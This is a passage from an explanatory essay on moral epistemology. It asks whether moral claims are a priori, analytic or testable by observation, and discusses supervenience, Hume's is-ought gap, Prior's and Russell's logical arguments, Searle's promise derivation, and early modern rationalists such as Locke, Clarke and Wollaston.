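# Is morality a logical property of actions? Whether moral claims can be tested by observation

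## What does it mean to call morality a logical property of actions?

To call morality a logical property of actions is to take an especially blunt form of the rationalist side in a long-running dispute over whether moral knowledge depends on observation. The dispute belongs to moral epistemology, the branch of philosophy that asks whether and how people know anything about right and wrong. Rationalists, including Immanuel Kant and many philosophers after him, hold that the basic principles of morality rest on reason alone. Their opponents hold that moral beliefs depend on experience, whether through perception, emotion or something like scientific inquiry.

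In its simplest form, the claim is that a complete description of an act, without moral words, fixes whether the act was right or wrong, and that anyone who has the description can work out the answer by thinking. The description includes who did what to whom, what they knew, what they had agreed beforehand, and what resulted. It leaves out moral words because a phrase like "he wrongly took the money" would already contain the answer. Further observation might show that the description was inaccurate, but not that an act of exactly that description has some other moral status.

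Chudnoff, in *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology*, imagines that you have promised to look after a friend's dog while the friend is away. The dog is unruly and you are fed up with it. Another friend offers you a long holiday, but if you go, you will neglect the dog and it will come to harm, perhaps serious harm. It seems clear that you ought to stay. You might feel shame when you imagine your friend's return, or look at the sleeping dog and see a companion that needs your care. Rationalists can accept all this, but they hold that at least part of your justification for thinking you ought to stay comes from reasoning with general principles about keeping promises and not causing harm.

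### Necessary, a priori, analytic

The phrase "logical property" is a little odd, because logical properties such as being contradictory belong to statements and arguments and not to acts. Presumably the thought is that a statement linking a description to a moral status ("breaking a promise is wrong, other things equal") is special in some way. There are three ways it could be special, and the slogan runs them together:

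- **Necessity.** Basic moral principles are necessary truths: they could not have been otherwise.
- **Knowledge.** Basic moral principles are a priori: a person can have justification for believing them that does not rely on sensory experience.
- **Meaning.** Basic moral principles are analytic: they are true in virtue of the meanings of their words or concepts, so anyone who denies one commits a contradiction.

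It is a simple a priori truth that a fortnight is longer than a week. You need experience to learn the word "fortnight", but once you understand it you do not have to time any fortnights. Experience can still bear on an a priori truth. A mathematician with a proof may rightly lose confidence in it on hearing that several colleagues have found a gap. So the claim that moral principles can be known a priori does not require the popular further claim that no observation could ever count against them. Chudnoff explains that some defenders of a priori moral knowledge think justification for basic moral principles must be a priori, while others think only that it can be, or that a priori justification is an ideal to aim at.

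"All bachelors are unmarried" is an analytic truth but not a strict logical truth. A strict logical truth, such as "all bachelors are bachelors", stays true whatever noun replaces "bachelor". Morality is not logical by this standard. Replacing "bad" with "round" in "pain is bad" makes the sentence false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* accordingly dismisses a strictly logical link between moral and other properties as a non-starter. Anyone defending the claim about meaning has to show that denying a moral claim contradicts the moral concepts in it, since grammar and words like "all" and "not" don't produce a contradiction.

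A truth can be necessary without being a priori or analytic. Chemists discovered empirically that water is H2O, and nobody could have worked this out by reflecting on the word "water". Yet many philosophers, following Saul Kripke's work of the early 1970s, think that water could not have been anything else. If some other compound had filled the lakes and rivers, it would have been a different substance that looked like water. A truth might also be a priori without being analytic. Kant thought arithmetic was like this, because he believed that our knowledge of numbers goes beyond what we need to understand statements about them. Philosophers dispute whether he was right about arithmetic, but his position is at least coherent.

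The same combinations are possible in ethics. A philosopher can think that goodness, like water, has an underlying nature that empirical inquiry uncovers. On that view, moral principles are necessary but not a priori. Another can think that reflection reveals that breaking promises is wrong, even though someone who denied it would not be contradicting herself. So an argument for one of the claims is not an argument for the others, and much confusion comes from philosophers who establish necessity and then assume the rest.

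### What depends on facts

Set out as an argument, the reasoning about the dog looks roughly like this:

1. People ought to keep their promises, other things equal.
2. You promised to look after the dog.
3. Nothing has cancelled the promise, and nothing outweighs it.
4. So you ought to look after the dog.

Line 2 is a matter of fact, which you can check from memory or a message on your phone. Line 3 is only partly factual. You can check your messages to see whether your friend has called off the journey, in which case the promise no longer binds you. Whether the dog will suffer is also a factual question, and the answer changes if a neighbour is willing to step in. But you could not learn by examining the dog whether a pleasant holiday could ever outweigh an animal's suffering. Line 1 mentions neither you nor the dog, and no discovery about either would bear on it. The argument cannot easily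 do without line 1 if David Hume was right that no "ought" follows from premises that state only what is the case.

Line 4 is an applied verdict, a moral judgement about a particular act, and line 1 is a candidate for a basic moral principle, one that does not rest on any particular fact about the world. A principle can be general without being basic. "Kicking dogs for fun is wrong" is general, but Väyrynen (2021) points out in *Against Moral Contingentism* that dogs might have had shells like armadillos and not minded being kicked, in which case kicking them would not have been wrong. Väyrynen calls principles that depend on such contingent facts impure. Pure principles might include Kant's categorical imperative or the utilitarian principle that one ought to maximise happiness.

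A rough test of which kind of principle a person holds is whether learning new facts could change their mind. Some people think capital punishment is permissible because they believe it deters murderers, and they would change their minds if evidence showed that it does not. Bennett, in *The Necessity of Moral Judgments*, contrasts them with someone whose view no factual discovery would change, and who therefore treats the permissibility of capital punishment as a necessary truth. The test shows how people treat a principle, not whether they are right to treat it that way. It also shows that philosophers disagree about which principles are basic. A utilitarian may well think the duty to keep promises is like the rule about kicking dogs, in that it holds because broken promises tend to make people unhappy and would lapse if they did not. For the utilitarian, the argument about observation then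 concerns the principle of maximising happiness.

Hardly anyone on either side thinks you could settle what to do about the dog without learning anything about it. Many writers accept the two-part structure. Rosen (2020), in *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, attributes it to the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that contingent facts and pure principles together explain why a person has a reason to do a particular thing. The two sides still disagree about the status of the principles.

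The division is not perfectly clean, however. *A critique of a priori moral knowledge* argues that we cannot know the content of some central moral propositions without empirical information. It examines four theories, including Henry Sidgwick's theory of self-evident axioms, and finds that each contains propositions that are either not knowable a priori or too indeterminate to serve their purpose. The argument might not apply to a fifth theory, but it suggests that a principle that looks free of empirical facts may depend on them through its terms. "Harm" is probably such a term, because one has to know something about dogs to know what the duty not to harm a dog requires.

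### Why supervenience makes the claim attractive

Suppose a bank manager wrongly embezzles a client's money. A second act exactly like it, down to the sum taken and the consequences, could not, it seems, be right. The thesis that two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect is called supervenience. The idea also applies outside ethics. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two paintings that are alike down to their microscopic physical structure must also be alike in the arrangement of colours on the canvas.

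Supervenience seems to support the view that morality is a logical property of actions, and philosophers did not arrive at it by observation. R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who brought the term into ethics, pointed out that if someone called one act right and another wrong while insisting that they were alike in every other way, we would be puzzled and might suspect that the speaker was misusing the words. In *God and Morality*, Richard Swinburne argues that our concept of the moral rules out a pair of worlds that are exactly alike except that an act is wrong in one and good in the other. He concludes that there must be logically necessary truths of the form "if an action has such and such non-moral properties, it is wrong".

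Part of this is right. If leaving the dog is wrong, and if supervenience holds across all possible worlds, then every possible act that fits the full description of your leaving is wrong as well. That gives us a necessary truth. It does not give us one that we can know by reflection, or one whose denial is a contradiction. Compare plutonium, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses in a related connection. Someone who has forgotten its atomic number can still be sure that all plutonium atoms have the same number of protons. To find out what the number is, somebody had to investigate. In the same way, I may be sure on reflection that all acts exactly like your leaving have the same moral status without being able to tell, by reflection, what that status is. In slightly more formal terms, the following two statements differ:

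- It is a conceptual truth that, for every wrong act, there is *some* non-moral description such that all possible acts fitting it are wrong.
- There is some *particular* non-moral description such that it is a conceptual truth that all acts fitting it are wrong.

The lower statement does not follow from the upper one, but Swinburne's conclusion needs it if "logically necessary" means that denial is contradictory. Roberts (2018) allows for this gap in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, where she remarks that the specific connections may well be an empirical matter, even for people who take the general thesis to be conceptual. Mawson raises a different objection to Swinburne in *God’s creation of morality*: if the necessary moral truths are analytic, they cannot be substantive principles.

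Supervenience also constrains moral views very little. It is compatible with the view that everyone ought always to do whatever I want. And the non-moral description that goes with wrongness might be an endless list of complete specifications of possible worlds, which would not help anyone decide what to do.

Nick Zangwill argues that when we judge an act wrong, we commit ourselves to its being wrong *because* of some other feature it has. We therefore need principles that link features to wrongness, and he thinks we can know them only a priori. But chess has the same structure. A move wins because of the position and the rules, and people learn the rules empirically. One could reply that moral principles, unlike the rules of chess, are not conventions. That may be true, but it is an additional premise that does not follow from the "because" in moral judgements.

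Some philosophers reject supervenience in the strong form that these arguments require. In *Moral supervenience*, Hattiangadi (2018) argues that we can conceive of a world with the same natural facts as ours in which some actual moral truth, such as that suffering is bad, does not hold. She thinks that if such a world is conceivable, it is possible. Rosen defends a similar view in *The Modal Status of Moral Principles*, on which pure moral principles are sometimes like laws of nature in that they could have been different. Väyrynen objects that this makes morality arbitrary. In a world that matches ours in every non-moral respect, your counterpart could be required to push someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five people, though you are forbidden to do so. The reasons for and against pushing are the same in both worlds, so it is hard to see why different principles should have authority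 over the two of you. The objection has force, but it relies on a view about moral authority and not on logic, so it does not show that supervenience follows from the concept of morality alone.

### The main answers

One view is that the principle that promises ought to be kept can be proved. Kant traced basic moral principles to the nature of practical reason, the capacity for deciding what to do, and others look for the proof in moral concepts. The artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that morality is logic is a recent, related view. Even people who like the comparison with mathematics accept that it has limits. Sayre-McCord (2013) writes in *Epistemology, Moral* that virtually no one thinks moral knowledge simply is mathematical or logical knowledge. The forum post *Morality Isn’t Logical* argues that ethics has no counterpart to checking a proof.

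On another view, the principle is *self-evident*, or at least we can know it without proof. Defenders of this view often appeal to moral intuition, a non-sensory state in which a moral claim seems true before any argument for it. They have to explain why a claim that seems obvious to one thoughtful person seems false to another.

On several views, moral principles are empirically testable. A hedonist who identifies value with the production of pleasure can study it like any other effect, and a cultural relativist can find out what is right by doing sociology. Sayre-McCord grants that such views make moral knowledge tractable, but asks how anyone knows that value is a matter of pleasure in the first place.

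Finally, the principle may be *neither true nor false*. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements primarily express something more like a plan or a desire than a belief. Many current versions of the view are milder and allow that moral sentences can be true in a thin sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains. Non-cognitivists can still recognise mistakes in moral reasoning. Hare, who was one of them, thought that people moralise largely to teach one another standards, and that nobody can learn a standard without a recognisable pattern to follow. He could therefore call you inconsistent if you condemned your friend for abandoning a dog but excused yourself in an identical case, without supposing that you had overlooked a moral fact.

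## Can facts alone establish that something ought to be done?

The argument about the dog included the premise that people ought to keep their promises, which no message on your phone could confirm. Hume's law is the thesis that you can't reach the conclusion without that premise. If you could, facts you can check would settle what you ought to do, and pure reason would have a much smaller role.

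Hume's law comes from a paragraph in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume complains that writers on morality begin by reasoning in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or describing human affairs, and then switch without warning from "is" to "ought". Readers hardly notice the switch, but Hume thinks it matters a great deal. He argues that "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer should explain it and also show how it could be deduced from entirely different relations, which seems inconceivable. Read strictly, the passage only requests an explanation, and scholars still disagree about whether Hume thought anyone could give one, as Smithies notes in *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*. Most later philosophers have read it as ruling out any deduction of "ought" from "is".

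### Four versions of the gap

Chudnoff separates four theses that are easy to run together:

- Logical: no moral statement follows by logic alone from non-moral statements.
- Conceptual: no moral statement follows from non-moral statements even when we add what the concepts in them mean.
- Metaphysical: no moral fact reduces to a collection of non-moral facts.
- Epistemic: non-moral beliefs are never enough, by themselves, to justify a moral belief.

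"I leave in a fortnight" entails "I leave in more than a week" because of what the words mean, not by logic alone. Someone who knows the first is still justified in believing the second, so a logical gap between claims does not imply an epistemic one. An epistemic gap does not imply a metaphysical one either. Many physicalists think that pain is nothing more than what happens in the body, but also that knowing all about the body would not tell you everything about the pain.

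The dispute over whether observation can test moral claims depends on the epistemic version. Philosophers have still put much work into the logical version, which seems obvious but is surprisingly hard to state correctly.

### Prior's dilemma

One might think that a valid argument cannot have anything in its conclusion that was not already in its premises, so that "ought" can't turn up at the end unless it was there at the start. The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that this is wrong. Take the following argument:

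1. The dog is asleep.
2. So either the dog is asleep or you ought to stay at home.

This is valid, because "A or B" follows from A whatever B may be. Is line 2 a moral statement? If it is, we have derived a moral conclusion from a plain fact about a dog. Suppose instead that it isn't, on the grounds that it does not tell you what to do. Then consider a day when the dog is awake:

1. The dog is not asleep.
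2. Either the dog is asleep or you ought to stay at home.
3. So you ought to stay at home.

This argument is also valid. We have just agreed that line 2 is not moral, and neither is line 1, but the conclusion clearly is. Whichever way we classify the "either/or" statement, one of the two arguments breaks the simple logical version of Hume's law. In Prior's example, the premise was that tea-drinking is common in England, and the moral half of the "either/or" statement was that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

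The logical version of the law concerns only what follows from what, so Prior's argument challenges it even though nobody has ever found out what to do in this way. If you knew that the dog was awake, your only likely reason for believing the "either/or" statement would be that you already thought you ought to stay, but that is a problem of justification. Defenders of the law can set aside some trivial counterexamples, such as arguments with contradictory premises, from which everything follows. They cannot set aside Prior's premises as easily, because each set is consistent.

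### What a barrier theorem proves

In *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, Brown concludes that the law is ambiguous, and that Prior refuted a strong reading of it but a weaker reading is true. Other logicians have looked for a similar thesis that is true and tried to prove it.

Charles Pigden's 1989 repair relies on the fact that the moral words in Prior's conclusion make no difference to the argument's validity. "The dog is asleep, so either the dog is asleep or you are a hedgehog" is just as valid. Pigden proved that if a moral word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, you can replace it with any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument remains valid. The proof works only if "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog" and not a logical word like "or", so Pigden has to deny that deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is really logic.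 Gerhard Schurz avoids this by letting "ought" be a logical word. He proves that, in such conclusions, you can change what is said to be obligatory and the argument remains valid. For example, you could replace "you ought to stay at home" with "you ought to go to the seaside". But Schurz needs a list of moral expressions, and Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, points out that people who argue about the law often disagree about what belongs on it.

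Russell's approach began with the discovery that Prior's trick also works outside ethics. Everyone accepts that you can't deduce a generalisation from a single instance. But "this swan is white" entails "either this swan is white or all swans are white", which raises the same dilemma about whether the conclusion is general. Similar puzzles arise about deducing the future from the past. In *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), Restall and Russell proposed a uniform treatment of such barriers to deduction. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, accepted most of it but objected to the part about ethics, partly because the descriptive statement "A is necessary" entails the normative statement "A is obligatory". Russell's later theorem allows for such cases.

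The theorem starts with a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could go. One is the actual world, and some are ideal. "You ought to stay" is true when you stay in every ideal world. If we change only which worlds count as ideal, "you ought to stay" can go from true to false, provided that you stay in some worlds and go in others, but "you promised to stay" can't. Russell uses this difference to define *normative* without a list of moral words. A statement is normative if such a change could turn it from true to false, and the same test applies to a set of premises taken together. Premises that no such change could turn from true to false are descriptive.

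The proof is short:

1. Suppose that some descriptive premises are true in a picture of this kind.
2. Suppose that, by changing which worlds are ideal, we can make the conclusion false.
3. The premises are still true after the change, because they are descriptive.
4. So there is a picture in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and the argument is invalid.

Descriptive premises therefore never entail a normative conclusion unless, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion would remain true whichever worlds were ideal. This exception covers the inference from "the dog is asleep" to "either the dog is asleep or you ought to stay at home", because if the dog is asleep, the second statement is true whichever worlds are ideal. If the premises are instead that either/or statement and "the dog is awake", they are normative taken together, since a change in which worlds are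 ideal could stop them from both being true. The exception also covers a case that George Mavrodes raised in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then the fact that you cannot be in two cities at once entails that it is not the case that you ought to be. That conclusion is true whichever worlds are ideal, because there is no world in which you are in two cities at once.

If the facts entail a normative statement, then the statement holds under every set of ideals, given those facts. So logic and facts can never support one set of ideals over another. This result is substantial, and it is probably what most people who quote Hume's paragraph have in mind.

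But the proof depends on letting any non-empty collection of worlds count as ideal, including one in which everybody tortures cats. That is reasonable in logic, where validity doesn't depend on the meanings of words like "torture". A philosopher who thinks that the concept of what ought to be excludes gratuitous torture would reject some of these collections. The proof does not show that this philosopher is mistaken, so the conceptual version of Hume's law needs a separate argument.

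Pigden (2025), reviewing Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, argues that the theorem does not support the view that moral statements are neither true nor false. Essentially the same proof shows that you can't deduce the future from the past, and nobody infers from this that predictions are neither true nor false. Pigden also argues that supervenience does not threaten the theorem, because the necessary connections it involves are not truths of logic.

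### Searle and the five dollars

The best-known attempt to cross the conceptual gap is Searle's, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, a paper of 1964. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
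5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle fills the gaps with extra premises. Line 2 follows if the circumstances are normal (Jones is not acting in a play, for example). Line 3 follows because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. Lines 4 and 5 follow if other things are equal. Searle regards these additions as facts about the case or about the meanings of words, not as moral principles. Russell's theorem does not rule out the derivation, because the derivation relies on what "promise" means.

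The standard reply is that the argument depends on two ways of using words like "promise" and "obligation". An anthropologist studying English speakers could go through all five lines and mean only that Jones did what these people call promising, and that according to them he ought to pay. Nothing would follow about what Jones really ought to do. Searle listed this objection himself and answered that a parallel argument in reported speech does no harm to the original, which we can take at face value. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a person who takes line 2 at face value is still stating only a fact. Sikora (1975) thought not. He agreed that a promise creates at least a prima facie obligation, one that other considerations might outweigh, but denied that we can establish on purely factual grounds that someone has promised.

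The point is easier to see with an institution that few of us like. Suppose that in some country a man who picks up a glove thrown at his feet thereby "undertakes" to fight a duel. A visitor who knows the rules can see a man pick up a glove and report that he has undertaken to fight. If she means only that he has done so under the local rules, it does not follow that he has any reason to risk killing somebody. If she means that he really is obliged to fight, she has endorsed duelling, and learning how the locals use the word could not force her to do that. Promising feels different, presumably because nearly everyone endorses it.

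Prior made a related point with an invented word, "tonk". Its rules allow you to infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Anyone who adopts the word can therefore prove anything. So an inference is not good just because a word's rules allow it. Even if the word "promise" carries a rule that leads from a fact to an obligation, we still need a reason to accept the rule. This seems to me a serious problem for Searle's version, though it does not show that every conceptual link between facts and obligations must fail. G. E. Moore tried to establish that broader claim with his open question argument.

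### Justifying a moral belief without a moral premise

Facts might justify moral beliefs even if they never entail them. Similarly, wet streets can justify you in thinking that it rained last night, though they don't entail that it did.

Sparks (2019), in *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument*, defends the view that facts alone can establish that something ought to be done. For example, you see that an old man has collapsed and is in pain, and on that basis you think you ought to help. The American philosopher William Frankena held that in such cases we always tacitly assume a moral principle. On his view, if I call an act wrong because it injured someone, I must be assuming that injurious acts are wrong. Sparks replies that hardly anyone believes this principle. I may think a woman acted wrongly because she dropped a bowling ball out of a window, without thinking that everyone who does this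 acts wrongly. A weaker principle, that injuring people always counts against an act, can also be doubted, since on a retributive view of punishment an act might be permissible partly *because* it injures. We could say instead that injurious acts are wrong, other things equal, but Sparks asks what this adds apart from a new worry about whether other things are equal.

Sparks also borrows a story from Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts the premises of a short geometrical argument but not its conclusion. Achilles persuades him to accept, as a further premise, that if the original premises are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise still does not draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another conditional, and then another. At some point a person must simply make the inference. Justified inference therefore can't always require a belief connecting the premises to the conclusion, and Frankena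 needs a special reason to require one in ethics.

Kieran Setiya defends a similar view. According to Kurth's (2013) review of Setiya's *Knowing Right from Wrong*, Setiya holds that evidence that an act is wrong is ultimately evidence that it has the non-moral features that make it wrong. On his view, there must be justification for the conditional "if an act has those features, it is wrong", but you need not believe it or be able to state it.

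Smithies goes further and argues that the inference can be a deduction. In an example from Gilbert Harman, you see some teenagers torturing a cat for fun and conclude that they are doing something wrong. According to Smithies, you know this without needing any further premise about torturing cats. One of his arguments is that the moral belief depends on the non-moral one. If a reliable witness told you that the teenagers were acting in a play, you would no longer know that they were doing wrong, even if you stubbornly went on believing that the torture was real. That is true, and it counts against the idea that we simply perceive the wrongness. But it doesn't count against Frankena's view, since he could say that you have lost one of your two premises.

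What kind of entailment could support such a deduction? Necessity is not enough. A glass of water necessarily contains oxygen, but an ancient scientist who knew that the glass held water could not deduce that it held oxygen. Smithies therefore introduces *evidential entailment*. If P evidentially entails Q, then no possible evidence makes P more probable than Q:

Pr(Q | e) ≥ Pr(P | e), for any evidence e.

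"This is red" evidentially entails "this is coloured". "This is water" does not evidentially entail "this contains oxygen", because the ancient scientist had good evidence for the first and none for the second. Smithies claims that "they are torturing a cat for fun" evidentially entails "they are doing something wrong". He argues that we should accept this because it explains our moral knowledge better than the alternatives do, but he doesn't offer a direct proof.

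Broken promises are a harder case, since your friend may have broken one to save a drowning toddler. The non-moral premise would have to rule out every such excuse, and nobody could list them all. Smithies answers that we know many things we never list. You know that there are no elephants, gorillas or waterfalls in your office, although you have probably never considered most of these possibilities. In the same way, you may know that your friend had none of the possible excuses.

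The theory implies that if two people know all the relevant facts about a hard case, such as the execution of Saddam Hussein, and still disagree about whether it was permissible, at least one of them is not perfectly rational. Smithies accepts this uncomfortable consequence and compares it to the requirement that a perfectly rational person know every truth of logic. He says our everyday standards of rationality are less strict.

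### Which features matter?

Suppose I infer from "I promised to care for the dog" that I ought to care for it, but I would have drawn the same conclusion from any premise that mentioned a dog (the example is adapted from Chudnoff). My conclusion is true, but my belief is not justified, because I responded to the mention of a dog and not to the promise. To infer well, I have to respond to the features that matter morally. If I can do that only with further moral information, such as that promises matter and the mere mention of a dog doesn't, then my non-moral beliefs did not justify the conclusion on their own, and the epistemic version of Hume's law survives.

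Smithies would say that I need a reliable disposition, not a further belief, and that it is enough if my habit of inference would not easily operate where the entailment was missing. This view has some merit. Someone who infers from wet streets that it rained is responding to the wetness, not the street names, and needs no opinion about which features of streets are relevant to rain. It would be odd to require such an opinion only in ethics.

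But someone from a cruel society might infer just as easily that torturing the cat is fine. Both Setiya and Smithies have to say that this person's belief is unjustified, because the facts do not support it. Kurth reports Setiya's remark that justification in ethics is "biased toward the truth". On this view, two people could be equally careful and confident, and only the one who was right would be justified. The view is coherent, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to know which of the two they are. The conditionals that link facts to verdicts also need justification, and Kurth thinks Setiya's account of how they get it leaves too much unexplained.

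Backes (2025), in *Against inferential moral knowledge*, defends Hume's law against this whole group of theories. Backes raises doubts about the leading accounts, constructs a new one to avoid their faults, and then argues that it fails too. This argument can't rule out a better account that nobody has thought of, but it gives inferentialists reason to explain what makes an inference respond to the right features. Chudnoff treats it as an open question whether they can do so without appealing to moral knowledge.

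### Does Hume's law make moral knowledge a priori?

Even if Backes is right that every justified moral inference includes a moral premise, we still have to ask how anyone is justified in believing that premise. Reason is one candidate, but Hume's law does not exclude others, because a barrier to deduction is compatible with knowledge that depends on experience. The barrier between particular and general claims is an example. No set of statements about particular pieces of copper entails that all copper conducts electricity, yet nobody thinks we know this a priori.

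The epistemic version is stronger because it denies that non-moral beliefs can support a moral belief even inductively. But it only concerns support from other beliefs. If people can perceive that an act is wrong, or learn it through an emotion such as guilt, they could acquire moral premises from experience without inference. The regress argument for intuition has to rule out these sources before it can conclude that moral premises are known a priori. *Making Moral Judgments on Adequate Grounds* (2025) describes another route, in which evidence for the non-moral facts that make an act wrong can justify the belief that it is wrong without any inference. If that is possible, a person could accept Hume's law and still hold that observation justifies moral judgments about particular acts.

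Oddly, a rationalist might do better to reject the law. Smithies asks us to suppose that someone is torturing a cat for fun. From this we deduce that the person is doing something wrong. We then drop the supposition and conclude that if anyone tortures a cat for fun, they are doing something wrong. This reasoning doesn't rely on observation, so if the deduction is good, it gives us a priori knowledge of a general moral principle without appealing to a special faculty of intuition.

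Chudnoff, drawing on the philosopher Crispin Wright, raises a possible problem. To draw the final conclusion, you seem to need some justification for judging that the wrongness follows from what you supposed. If that justification comes from an intuition, then intuition was the source of the knowledge after all. Aaron Zimmerman, whose work Smithies builds on, agrees, against Hume's law, that we can infer moral conclusions from non-moral premises alone, but he rejects moral rationalism.

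## Is doing wrong a kind of contradiction?

Suppose Frankena was right, and you cannot justify staying with the dog without a premise such as "promises ought to be kept". We could still reach that premise by reason if breaking a promise were a sort of contradiction. Someone who left the dog would then be making the same kind of mistake as someone who agrees that two and three are five but denies that five is two and three. Several philosophers of the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries believed something like this, and Kant's universal law test is the best-known later attempt to make the idea work.

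### Morality as a branch of mathematics

John Locke was an empiricist who thought that all our ideas come from experience, yet he wrote in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that morality can be demonstrated, as mathematics can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy* traces this to a difference Locke saw between ideas like *cat* and ideas like *triangle*. We form the idea of a cat to match certain animals, and we may always have missed something about them. We put the idea of a triangle together ourselves, and because it does not have to match anything, we can know it completely. Locke thought that moral ideas such as justice are like the triangle, so truths about justice would hold even if nobody were just.

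He gave two examples of moral demonstrations. The first is that where there is no property there is no injustice, because property is a right to something and injustice is the violation of such a right. The second is that no government allows absolute liberty, because government means establishing a society on laws that people must follow, and absolute liberty means that everyone does as they please.

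Both arguments work if you accept the definitions, but neither shows what anyone ought to do. A landlord and a revolutionary who wants to abolish property could agree about the first argument. Someone who thinks it unjust to beat a beggar who owns nothing must either reject Locke's definition or stretch "property" to cover the beggar's own body. Locke blamed disagreements about definitions on prejudice and careless thinking. That may explain some of them, but even a perfect definition of "property" would not show that we ought to respect property.

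Locke hoped to build a whole moral system from two ideas, that of God and that of ourselves as rational beings. In 1693 his friend William Molyneux pressed him to write it, but he never did. Duncan, in *Morality and Relations before Hume*, quotes Locke's later remark that unassisted reason had never worked out the entire law of nature from unquestionable principles. Duncan takes this to show that Locke found the task difficult, not that he had given it up as impossible.

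Others tried to base morality on relations in the world. Hume thought this approach began with the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche. Malebranche held that a man is more perfect than a horse and a horse more perfect than a stone, and that we can see this by reason as clearly as we see that one number is larger than another. He concluded that we ought to love each thing in proportion to its perfection. Duncan observes that such a ranking might seem to be only a list of facts, and that Malebranche also needs the claim that our love should follow the ranking.

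Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and defender of Isaac Newton, faced the same difficulty. He published his theory in 1706, and it fills CCEL's *Proposition I*. Duncan's analysis divides it into three stages. First, things stand in relations to one another, as God does to the people he created. Second, these relations give certain conduct its *fitness*, or roughly its appropriateness. Third, rational beings are obliged to do what is fit. Clarke thought all this so plain that a person who denied it would be like a geometer who insisted that a crooked line is straight.

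But we cannot infer that people ought to worship God just from the fact that God created them. We also seem to need the premise that it is fit to worship creators, and a separate premise for each of the other relations Clarke relies on. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, whom Duncan quotes, allowed that requirements often *seem* to arise directly from the facts of a situation, but he thought this fell far short of a demonstration.

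Clarke's best argument concerns equity, the duty to treat other people as you could reasonably expect them to treat you. If one line is equal to another, the other is equal to it. In the same way, Clarke argues, if I judge it reasonable for you to do something for me, I thereby judge it reasonable for me to do it for you in similar circumstances. He concludes that "Iniquity is the very same in action as falsity or contradiction in theory".

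Wrongdoing can involve a real inconsistency, but it lies between a person's judgements, not in the act itself, where Clarke puts it. Suppose you would be outraged if a friend broke a promise to look after your dog, but you think you may break the same promise to her, and you can't point to any difference between the cases. Your two judgements conflict, at least if supervenience holds. If you instead admit that you ought to stay with her dog but leave anyway, your judgements are consistent and you behave just as badly. In the CCEL text, Clarke himself says that nobody can withhold assent from a plain truth, but anyone can refuse to act on what is plainly right. He still calls the refusal an absurdity, which treats an action as if it were a statement.

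Equity also does not constrain people who are consistently callous and neither expect help nor give it. Even everyone else needs some moral knowledge to apply the rule. Clarke considers a magistrate sentencing a criminal. In the criminal's place, the magistrate would presumably want to go free. Clarke says the magistrate should instead ask what reason and the public good would oblige the criminal to accept. The magistrate therefore has to know what is reasonable before he can apply the rule.

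Clarke is better at finding contradictions in theories than in acts. He understood Thomas Hobbes to hold that nothing is unjust until people have made agreements, and he asked why anyone would then have to keep an agreement. If Hobbes answers that keeping it is right, then something was right before any agreement. Hobbes could perhaps reply that people fear what will happen if agreements collapse, but fear gives them only a motive to keep agreements, not a duty. Clarke's argument makes it hard to see how the duty to keep promises could itself come from a promise, though it doesn't prove that we have that duty.

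### Can an act deny a truth?

William Wollaston, a contemporary of Clarke's, tried to show that wrong acts really do contradict something. In Standard Ebooks' *Of Moral Good and Evil*, the opening of his book on natural religion, he points out that conduct can have a meaning. If soldiers fire on an approaching troop, they declare that the troop are enemies, and if the troop are really friends, the declaration is false. Applied to promises, his argument runs roughly as follows:

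1. A promises B never to do a certain thing.
2. A does it.
3. This act is inconsistent with A's having promised, so by acting A denies having promised.
4. But A did promise, so A has denied a truth.
5. No act that denies a truth can be right.
6. So A's act was not right.

Line 3 is hard to accept. You can leave the dog and still admit, even in a note of apology, that you promised to look after it. Leaving is inconsistent with *keeping* the promise, but not with having made it. We might say you were acting as if you had never promised, but we say this because we think that people who have promised ought to act differently. Without that moral premise, your leaving would imply nothing about whether you had promised.

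Wollaston's remarks about charity point to the same gap. He says that I do not deny that a man is poor by giving him nothing, any more than I deny that a man has a squalid beard by not shaving him. But he limits this to poor people to whom I am "under no particular obligation". We therefore have to know our obligations before we can tell which omissions are denials.

He also compares cruelty to treating a man as a post, as if the man could not feel. Some cruelty is like that, but a torturer acts on the truth that his victim feels pain, since there would be no point in torturing a post.

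If an act is wrong because it involves a falsehood, honest mistakes should be wrong too. On Wollaston's account, the soldiers who fire on their friends by mistake have still declared something false. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, imagines a man who sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly thinks it is delicious, and chooses the wrong way to reach it. He has made two errors, but nobody would call him vicious. Hume adds that truth and falsehood have no degrees, so on this account all wrongs would be equally bad, whether they concerned an apple or a kingdom.

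Hume argues that the false beliefs an act produces in other people can't be what makes it wrong. He imagines a passer-by who glimpses him through a window with his neighbour's wife and takes her for Hume's wife. The affair has caused a false belief, though he was not trying to cause one. If that belief were the source of the wrong, he could have made the affair innocent by closing the curtains. Nor can the wrong consist in the wrongdoer's being mistaken about what is right, since there must already be a right and a wrong for anyone to be mistaken about them.

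### The oak and the sapling

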